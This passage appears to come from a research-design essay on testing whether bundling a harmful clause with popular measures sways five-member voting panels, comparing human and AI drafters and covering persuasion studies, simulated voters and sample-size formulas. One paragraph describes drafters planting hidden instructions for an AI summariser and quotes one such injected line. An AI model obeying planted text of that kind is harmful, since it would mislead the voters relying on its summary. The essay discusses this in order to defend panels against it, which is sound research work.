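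### What the drafter wants and knows

The drafter's only goal should be to get H passed. A human drafter would earn a bonus for each panel that passes it and nothing for the rest of the package. An AI drafter would be instructed to pursue the same goal. The antagonist that Jones and colleagues studied had a broader aim and would sometimes prefer the panel to reject the package.

The drafter can't change the wording or size of H. If it could, it would probably soften the clause for difficult panels, and the pass rates would no longer refer to the same clause.

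The drafter can choose four companions from a list of 20. There are 4,845 possible combinations, far too many to try on real panels, so it has to predict how members will react. A week before the vote, members would answer a long questionnaire about their politics and many local measures, including the 20 companions but not H. The answers would show the drafter fairly well what each member wants, but it would still have to work out who would mind H least.

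#### How well models can predict members

Predicting what a population thinks is the easier task. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared a small, older model's predictions with the answers of about 60,000 Americans to 84 policy questions. They divided respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. They asked the model for each group's whole distribution of answers, and separately had it answer 20 times as a member of the group. The first method came closer to the real distribution in 77 percent of cases, and the simulated individuals in the second were far too alike.

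A drafter who needs three votes out of five has to predict individuals, and the evidence that models can do this is more mixed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a study in which models with access to long interviews and surveys predicted people's answers to other questions 86 percent as well as those people later reproduced their own answers. Models in another study were right 71.7 percent of the time. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error can be misleading. On personality questionnaires, many models mostly guessed what people in general would say and missed what was distinctive about each person.

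*Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a test closer to a panel vote. Thirty students in a Stanford class voted on ten real shareholder proposals and later trained personal AI agents to vote as they would. The agents matched the students' votes 62 percent of the time on average, compared with about 50 percent for guessing, though two agents matched all ten.

If a drafter needs three particular members and judges each one correctly 62 percent of the time, independently, it will be right about all three only 24 percent of the time. At 71.7 percent accuracy, that rises to 37 percent. An actual drafter should do better because it can choose the members it is surest of and add companion clauses to win a fourth vote. Still, a model accurate enough to impress pollsters may be a fairly weak adversary for a panel of five.

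Models also differ greatly in accuracy. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested how well several models could predict how much support Americans think various climate policies have. The average error was about 4 percentage points for one model and 17 for another. Researchers should therefore test several models on the separate sample and use the most accurate one as the drafter.

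How information is presented matters too. In one of Fuad Ali's experiments, the proposer saw every group's payoffs, but its offers led to an agreement that helped everyone in only 6 of 60 games. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. In another experiment, a different model received a similar count and instructions to assume that voters support plans that benefit them and oppose plans that hurt them. This increased by 32 percentage points how often it chose the plan that was most profitable for itself among those that could pass.

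An AI drafter may thus be a much weaker adversary with only a table of answers than with a tool for counting votes. The experiment should give both AI and human drafters a tool that estimates each member's vote on any combination of companion clauses.

#### Practice and fresh panels

Drafters need practice, because their first packages will be a poor measure of what a determined adversary could do. Each drafter might get 100 practice panels and learn after every vote which members voted yes. The results should come from other panels, because a drafter who tries many packages and keeps the most successful one will be selecting partly for luck.

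Suppose a drafter tries 20 packages on five panels each, and every package has a true pass rate of 50 percent. At least one package will almost certainly pass four or five times, and the chance that at least one passes all five is 47 percent. If the researchers reported that package's practice results, they would overstate its pass rate as 80 or 100 percent.

*Beyond majority common ground in human and AI decision systems*, a thesis on searching for widely acceptable policies, has a similar difficulty. It used language models to find rewrites that increased agreement among simulated voters. In a later survey of people, 58.1 percent agreed with one proposition, but the survey did not include the original wording for comparison. The thesis therefore treats the simulated gain as a way to screen ideas, not as a forecast. The panel experiment supplies the missing comparison by testing the clause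 alone and with random companions, provided that researchers run all the groups at the same time.

### Human and AI drafters

Half of the adversarial packages should come from people and half from an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best evidence that the source could matter. In the first three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift towards the position, compared with a neutral chat.

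| Who argued for the policy | Shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI system | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants who began by opposing the position correspond to panel members who would reject the clause. Of these participants, 48 percent supported the position after talking to the AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

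The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI system wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

The experiment should separate choosing the companion provisions from arguing for them. It should also control for length, since comparing a 20-page AI draft with a two-page human draft would mostly measure length again. In the main test, the researchers write all the provisions and drafters only choose the four companions. In an additional test, drafters also write a covering memo of at most 300 words. A final version removes the word limit for the AI drafter, since nobody would impose one in a real town hall.

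It's quite possible that an AI drafter will write better memos than a lobbyist but be worse at choosing which clauses to bundle with a harmful one. The agents in the Stanford class could trade tokens for votes, and many of them paid agents who were already voting their way. These agents ran on a small model, and a stronger one with a vote-counting tool would probably do better.

The human drafters should be people with drafting experience, such as legislative staff, lobbyists and municipal lawyers. To make the contest fair, the researchers could follow Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave debaters advance notice, paid preparation, live practice and large prizes. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a coaching tool that showed debaters what the AI system would have said in their place. The coaching did not produce a statistically significant improvement, so a few hours of training may not be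 enough to make students as skilled as professional drafters.

### Running the vote

Every panel should use the same voting rule, three votes out of five, and face the same default. The simplest default is that a no vote ends the session and none of the measures can return. Members should answer a question about the default before they vote, because they need to understand it to vote sensibly. The drafter should make only one proposal, since repeated proposals could give it the extra power that Ali and colleagues describe.

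Members might have ten minutes to read the proposal and ten minutes to discuss it in a shared text chat. Because they get the same time for every document, they have less time per page for a long one, as they often do in practice. The drafter stays out of the chat and can't send private messages. Otherwise it could ask members one at a time what they would settle for, as some proposers in the laboratory effectively did. Researchers can also use the chat to check whether anyone mentioned the clause before the vote, and what happened next.

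Members should not see each other's ballots, since open ballots make vote trading easier. The item-by-item panels get the provisions in random order and vote on all of them before learning any result. After the vote, every member takes the recognition test described in the previous section.

The logistics are manageable. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an online experiment in which 216 Americans bargained in groups of three on Deliberate Lab, a free platform for experiments with groups of people and AI agents. Each participant played two games in half an hour and received $4 plus the gains from one game chosen at random. Panels of five are harder to assemble because one absence spoils the group, so researchers should invite six or seven people at a time and pay those they don't need.

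Online participants still lack a council member's experience and duty to constituents. Once the main test has shown which ballots differ, researchers could run a smaller version with current or former council members to check whether the same differences appear.

### Consent and debriefing

Members need to agree to let the drafter study their questionnaire answers in order to win their votes. The consent form should disclose this, along with the fact that the drafter may be a person or an AI system and may have goals they don't share. It should not mention the clause. The warning could make members more careful than a real council would be, but all the groups receive it, so it should lower overall pass rates more than it distorts comparisons between ballots.

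Drafters should not be allowed to lie. If they could, a yes vote might mean only that members believed a false description of H. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate policies on behalf of simulated people, then repeated the exercise with 746 human participants. They changed the agents' instructions to require honesty before the human participants took part. The panel experiment should also require honesty, and someone should check each memo before members see it. Because a real adversary might lie, the results would probably understate what it could achieve.

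The researchers should also write the summaries themselves, because a drafter could hide instructions in the documents for an AI system that summarised them. An appendix to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) lists such planted passages. One contains an appeal to think of the children, followed by an instruction that the proposal "must be declared the only acceptable consensus statement".

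No member should leave with less than her promised payment. In the paid version, H can take away only part of the $10 that members receive on top of that payment.

Afterwards, the researchers should point out the harmful clause to each member, explain why the drafter packaged it with those other clauses, and let her withdraw her data. They should also go through the memo's claims one by one, because in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, participants' sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. Five to ten months later, the AI system's effect on those participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable. Using a fictional town lowers the risk of changing members' views on a real policy, but they may still leave with a more favourable opinion of, say, weaker auditing. The researchers should contact some of them again a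 few months later to check.

### Simulated panels as a pilot

Running ten groups of five-member panels with two kinds of materials will be expensive. Using language models as the members would be much cheaper, and is a good idea for some purposes. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) proposes using simulated participants to find and repair faults in an experiment's materials before people see them. Simulated panels could reveal an ambiguous clause, a comprehension question with two right answers, or a fault in the voting software.

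Language models are a poor substitute for people in measuring the bundling effect itself. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as the predictions of simple statistical models. But the language models' estimates of how much the messages changed people's answers were off by about 9 percentage points, twice the error of the simple models.

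This can happen because an effect is the difference between two figures, and the errors in those figures can add up. Suppose 20 percent of real panels pass the clause alone and 50 percent pass it in a package. If the simulated figures are 13 and 57 percent, each is off by only 7 points, but the estimated bundling effect is 44 points instead of 30. The researchers can't fix this by making the simulation more lifelike. When Li and Ji gave the models examples of real answers, individual answers became more accurate, but the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

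Some evidence is more favorable to simulation. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a study of 70 preregistered experiments in which simulated effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones. The simulation therefore ranked the effects well, but it may still have exaggerated all of them. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that some models reproduced the direction of human results while others exaggerated or distorted their size. Li and Ji also used small models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. For now, simulations might help researchers choose which ballots to test, but not estimate how many harmful clauses a ballot would stop.

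Panels raise further problems because simulated voters' behaviour depends heavily on the model and its instructions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews 15 studies that compared language models with people in strategic games, and each study found at least one difference. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), several studies find that models reject unfair offers much as people do, unless they are told to be purely rational. Fuad Ali's voters, who were told to maximise their group's payoff, accepted all 37 offers that helped everyone and never accepted a loss. An experimenter could therefore make a simulated panel tough or compliant with one sentence in its instructions.

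In Sarker and colleagues' games, every party had a private threshold below which it should have refused a deal. The table shows how often the parties made a deal, and how often they made a deal that at least one party should have refused.

| Model | Any deal | Deal below a party's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |
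| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

"Reasoning" means that the model works through the problem before answering. Switching it off made GPT-5.4-Mini far more willing to accept bad deals. A researcher who chose that setting might conclude that panels are nearly defenceless, while one who chose Gemini might conclude the opposite.

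Simulated members may be too agreeable when the policies are realistic. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents wrote rules for groups of AI systems on behalf of simulated people. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the text. To get real disagreement, they had to make the agents divide a fixed budget. A panel this agreeable would probably pass a harmful clause whether it appeared alone or in a package, so the measured bundling effect would be small even if bundling sways less agreeable panels.

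For the same reason, a drafter should not practice only on simulated panels. It might learn to exploit the quirks of one model and then fail with people. Human practice panels are expensive, so the drafter could use simulated ones to discard hopeless packages and test the rest on people. Before the human vote, the researchers should also record the simulated panels' predictions for each of the ten groups. Comparing those predictions with the results would show whether later experiments on packages can rely more on simulation.

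## Measuring the bundling effect and sizing the study

A panel counts as accepting the clause if it passes the clause alone or in a package. Researchers can estimate the bundling effect, and roughly where it comes from, by comparing four of the groups. The rates in this table are invented.

| What the panel votes on | Panels that accept the clause | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Clause alone, summarised | 10% | – |
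| Item-by-item ballot, summarised | 12% | 2 points |
| Package, summarised | 30% | 18 points |
| Package, full text only | 41% | 11 points |

The whole effect is 31 points. Two of them come from seeing the clause alongside other measures, because members on the item-by-item ballot read it next to measures they like but still vote on it separately. Another 18 come from the forced joint vote, since the summarised package has the same text as the item-by-item ballot but takes a single vote. The last 11 come mostly from members who miss the clause when there is no summary. The three increases always add up to the whole effect because each starts from the rate where the previous one ended.

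Some of those 11 points may come from length alone. If 16 percent of panels accept the clause by itself in a padded text, the bundling effect among panels that read a full text is 25 points instead of 31. Researchers should report both figures.

### What can spoil the division

A summary is supposed to make members notice the clause without changing their opinion of it. But a member who reads one line about a library and another about dismissing the auditor may become suspicious of the drafter. If this suspicion lowered acceptance of the summarised package from 35 to 30 percent, the table would show an effect of 18 points for the joint vote and 11 for failure to notice, when the true effects were 23 and 6.

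*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It compares an experiment that varies a feature of a hypothetical candidate with one that also fixes a second feature. The difference between the two results, called the eliminated effect, is informative only if fixing the second feature doesn't change people's answers in some other way. To check whether panels distrust the summaries, researchers could give some panels the full text and a short quiz on every provision. If those panels vote like the panels given summaries, distrust is probably not a serious problem.

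Differences of this kind are also hard to reproduce. In the candidate experiments, estimates of the ordinary effects from three online samples correlated above 0.90, while estimates of the eliminated effects correlated between 0.45 and 0.59. The 31-point total would therefore be more reliable than its split into 2, 18 and 11.

Popular measures in the package could even make members less willing to accept the clause. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which people judged two killings by starving sailors. In one case the crew drew lots, and in the other the captain and mate killed a sleeping apprentice. People who judged the apprentice case first rated the defence of necessity at 51.5 out of 100 for reasonableness. Those who had already read about the lots rated it at 36.2, perhaps because they knew that a fairer method was possible. A good measure for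 the river might likewise draw attention to what is wrong with a waste-water permit. The first increase in the table would then be negative, and the other two would have to be larger to reach the same total.

### Who wanted what

The 18 points from the joint vote could come partly from members who accept the clause to get the rest of the package, and partly from majorities that combine supporters of different provisions. To tell these apart, researchers need each member's private rating of every provision, for example from −10 to 10, where 0 means she doesn't care. Members should give these ratings after the vote, along with the recognition test.

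In the five-member example from the section on theory, the package of H, A and B passes 3–2, and all three members who vote yes dislike H. Baharav and colleagues give an example with the same vote and very different ratings. Three voters each dislike a different one of the package's three measures and like the other two. The remaining two voters dislike all three. The package passes 3–2 although each measure has only two supporters.

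Researchers can distinguish these cases by re-adding each member's ratings without the clause. The first package would pass 5–0 without H, so members accepted H only to get the other measures. Removing any one measure from the second package leaves one voter who gains and two who are indifferent. If those two abstain, the package fails 1–2, so its majority depended on combining what different members wanted. Researchers could repeat this calculation for every panel that passed a package and report how many panels fall into each category.

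A member who has just approved a clause may understate how much she disliked it to justify her vote. The paid version of the experiment can test for this because researchers know what each provision was worth to each member. If members who lost $3 from H rate it near zero after voting yes, the ratings from the realistic ordinances probably have the same problem.

### From individual votes to panel decisions

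Surveys measure how many people accept a package, but the direct experiment measures how many panels do. If each of five members independently votes yes with probability p, the chance of at least three yes votes is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five yes votes. There are ten ways to pick three yes voters out of five, and five ways to pick four. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses the same reasoning to prove Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as a group grows, if each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

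When individual support is 30 percent, a panel approves about 16 percent of the time. At 50 percent support, it approves 50 percent of the time. Under majority rule, this 20-point rise in individual support therefore raises panel approval by 34 points.

Majority rule shrinks the effect on very unpopular clauses. In a panel of five, a rise in individual support from 10 to 20 percent raises the chance of panel approval only from 1 to 6 percent. Majority rule magnifies small changes when individual support is between about 24 and 76 percent, and shrinks them outside that range. The 10-point effect among all of Rodden and Gallego's respondents, from 27 to 37 percent, would become 14 points in a panel that size.

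#### What discussion changes

Members who talk to each other don't vote independently. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) notes that deliberation and shared sources of information can correlate votes, and that adding voters helps little when the correlation is high. If all five members copied one of them, the panel would approve as often as an individual, and the 34 points would shrink to 20. If half the panels did this and the rest voted independently, approval would rise from 23 to 50 percent, or 27 points.

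Discussion may also change which side wins. *Student progress decision-making in programmatic assessment*, which draws on research about juries, reports that 90 percent of verdicts go the way of the majority on the first ballot. If panels behave like juries, the formula should work fairly well with the votes members would cast before discussion. But jurors have all heard the same evidence. In a full-text group, perhaps only one member has noticed the clause, and by mentioning it she could change more votes than a juror usually does.

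To measure this, researchers could ask a random half of the panels to vote privately before the discussion and keep the results secret. Comparing the early and final votes would show how often discussion led a panel to reject a clause it would have accepted, and how often it did the opposite. The other half would skip the early vote, because people who have already committed themselves may be harder to persuade.

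### How many panels the study needs

Because members of a panel influence one another, researchers should count each panel as one observation. Treating the 310 members of 62 panels as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of observations, n, needed in each of two groups. If the groups' approval rates are a and b, and m is their average, then

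n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)².

The figure 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of finding a difference when there isn't one, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists.

If the study aims to detect a rise in panel approval from 10 to 30 percent, a is 0.1, b is 0.3 and m is 0.2. The two terms in the square bracket come to 1.11 and 0.46. The square of their sum is about 2.46, and dividing that by 0.04 gives about 62 panels, or 310 people, in each group. The ten groups would need 3,100 people, and using both the paid and the realistic materials would double that to 6,200.

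The next table applies the formula to the invented rates from the beginning of this section.

| What researchers want to detect | Rates | Panels per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole effect | 10% and 41% | 30 | 150 |
| Forced joint vote | 12% and 30% | 80 | 400 |
| Failure to notice | 30% and 41% | 296 | 1,480 |
| Company of other measures | 10% and 12% | about 3,840 | about 19,200 |

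The whole effect is much easier to detect than its parts. As Hickey and colleagues point out, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. Even a difference of 5 percentage points requires a large sample. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that a study comparing surgery rates of 5 and 10 percent needs 433 patients per group. With five-member panels in place of patients, that would be 2,165 people per group.

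With 62 panels per group, researchers would almost certainly fail to detect the 2-point effect, so a negative result would not show that bundling a clause with popular measures is harmless. Kang (2021), in *Sample size determination and power analysis using the G*Power software*, says that researchers cannot interpret a negative result without knowing the study's power. He recommends calculating power before the study, since calculations based on a negative result tend to make any study look too small.

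Detecting an effect also takes fewer panels than measuring it precisely. With 62 panels per group and approval rates of 10 and 30 percent, the 95 percent margin of error on the 20-point difference would be about 14 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 460 panels per group.

These numbers are right only if every panel finishes. If one panel in ten breaks up because somebody leaves, researchers need to start with 69 panels to end with 62.

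### Harmless packages and the two kinds of error

If all the packages were harmful, a panel that rejected everything would get a perfect score, even though it would lose every good measure. Some panels therefore need to vote on harmless packages, in which a neutral clause of the same length and style replaces the harmful one.

Researchers can then report two error rates for each kind of ballot. The false approval rate is the share of harmful packages that panels approve, and the false rejection rate is the share of harmless packages that they reject. An error in the outcome does not necessarily mean that any member judged wrongly, since a member may have voted yes to save the companion measures.

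On the item-by-item ballot, researchers can count how often panels reject the popular measures. Each of the three package ballots needs an additional group with harmless packages, which brings the total to 13 groups. With 62 panels per group, one set of materials requires 806 panels and 4,030 people.

A ballot that leads panels to approve fewer harmful packages may also lead them to reject more harmless ones. Suppose that panels using ballot X approve 20 percent of harmful packages and reject 50 percent of harmless ones, while panels using ballot Y approve 30 percent and reject 10 percent. If 50 of a town's next 1,000 packages are harmful, panels using X would approve 10 of them and panels using Y would approve 15. But panels using X would also reject 475 harmless packages, compared with 95 for Y. X is better only if approving a harmful package does more than 76 times as much damage as rejecting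 a harmless one. X looks much better if an adversary writes most of the packages, because more of them would then be harmful.

The number of yes votes needed to pass a package also affects both rates. Suppose each member of a five-person panel independently votes against 40 percent of harmful packages and 10 percent of harmless ones. If three yes votes are enough, the panel blocks 32 percent of harmful packages, fewer than a single member would, and 1 percent of harmless ones. If four are needed, any two members can block a package, and the panel blocks 66 percent of harmful packages and 8 percent of harmless ones.

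*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) explains why a simple majority can do so badly. For a large group to reduce both false alarms and misses, the share of members needed to raise an alarm must lie between an individual's false-alarm rate and correct-alarm rate. Here those rates are 10 and 40 percent, so a majority threshold is too high. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* finds that combining the judgements of several radiologists reduced both kinds of error, with little further gain beyond about nine readers.

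Radiologists all want the correct diagnosis, and the quorum model also assumes that members share a goal. But panel members often disagree about what they want, and a blocking minority can hold out for favours. These results are therefore enough to justify testing a rule requiring four votes in a follow-up, but not enough to recommend it.

### Acceptance at different levels of harm

A single version of the clause can't show how much harm a panel will tolerate. In the paid experiment, researchers can vary the amount H takes from each member between $1 and $5 and plot the share of panels that approve. With the companions A and B from the five-member example, the results might look like this, again using invented approval rates.

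| Loss from H per member | Panel's total if the package passes | Panels that approve | Average loss from H per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 95% | $0.95 |
| $2 | $4 | 85% | $1.70 |
| $3 | −$1 | 60% | $1.80 |
| $4 | −$6 | 20% | $0.80 |
| $5 | −$11 | 5% | $0.25 |

The break-even point is a loss of $2.80, where the package leaves the panel's total payoff unchanged. By linear interpolation between the second and third rows, about 65 percent of panels would approve the package at that loss. Approval would fall to 50 percent at a loss of $3.25. At losses between $2.80 and $3.25, most panels would approve a package that left them worse off overall than passing nothing.

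The setter model predicts a much steeper curve, with every panel approving below $4 and none above it. If the real curve is already close to zero at $2.80, members' refusal of small gains protects the panel well. If it stays high beyond $4, members have probably missed the clause or misjudged its cost. Comparing the curves for summarised and full-text packages would help show which.

The last column shows the average loss (the loss multiplied by the approval rate). In this example, a drafter choosing the size of H to maximise the average loss would choose $3, because a harsher clause would fail too often. The main test keeps H fixed, so the curve is the best guide to what a drafter who could vary H would do.

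Researchers could draw a similar curve for the realistic ordinances by varying how much waste water the town may discharge. The break-even point would be harder to find, because they would first have to decide how much pollution a library is worth.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

Thirteen groups allow 78 pairwise comparisons. Even if no ballot had any effect, about four of these would look statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Researchers who reported only those four could make it look as if the ballots had an effect.

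The usual safeguard is preregistration, which means publishing the research plan before collecting data. It works only if the plan is specific. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. It found no evidence that preregistration by itself reduced p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Many registrations had no analysis plan, or too little detail to limit researchers' later choices. The evidence was consistent with less p-hacking in trials that did have an analysis plan.

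A useful plan for this experiment would list the clauses and companions, define what counts as recognising the clause, and specify how to handle a panel that loses a member halfway through. It would also name a few main comparisons, such as the clause alone in a padded text versus the adversarial full-text package, the summarised package versus the item-by-item ballot, and adversarial versus random companions.

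A simple way to allow for three comparisons is to divide the 5 percent risk of a false finding among them. Each group would then need 83 panels instead of 62 to detect a rise from 10 to 30 percent. Researchers can still explore the other 75 comparisons if they label the results as suggestions for later experiments.

### Stated and paid choices

Votes on a fictional town have no consequences for the voters, who may vote differently when something is at stake. *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (Fitzgerald, 2026) cites analyses in which people overstated what they would pay for goods by 35 to 200 percent when they didn't have to pay.

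This gap doesn't necessarily distort the bundling effect. If hypothetical votes raise approval by 10 points both for the clause alone and for the package, the difference between them stays the same. But hypothetical votes can also distort the effect without changing average approval. Suppose that panels with real stakes approve the clause 10 percent of the time alone and 30 percent of the time in a package, while panels with hypothetical stakes approve it 20 percent of the time in both cases. Average approval is 20 percent in both groups, but the bundling effect is 20 points with real stakes and zero with hypothetical ones, so a researcher who compared only the averages would miss the distortion.

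Fitzgerald re-analysed three experiments that varied both the stakes (real or hypothetical) and another treatment, and found that the usual comparison of average outcomes was often misleading about the bias in the treatment's effect. Sometimes it had the wrong sign. *Validating Hypothetical Surveys Using Binding Public Referenda* compared people's stated choices with later votes in a binding referendum and found no evidence of hypothetical bias. This suggests that people can predict their own votes on a measure, but it is limited reassurance for a study of bundling, which has to compare the clause alone with the package under both real and hypothetical stakes.

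The version with a real charity is well suited to testing whether the bundling effect changes when the money is real. Researchers could randomly tell half the panels that the $50 donation and the members' payments are real, and ask the other half to imagine them. Within each half, some panels would vote on the clause alone and others on the package.

Such a test needs many participants because it compares the effect of packaging under real stakes with its effect under imagined ones. Suppose that packaging raises approval from 10 to 30 percent with real stakes and from 10 to 40 percent with imagined ones. Detecting that 10-point difference between the effects with 80 percent power would take about 500 five-person panels in each of the four groups, or 10,000 people. Researchers could reduce this to 2,000 people by having them vote alone. They would then learn whether imagined stakes distort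 individual votes, but not whether discussion removes the distortion or makes it worse.
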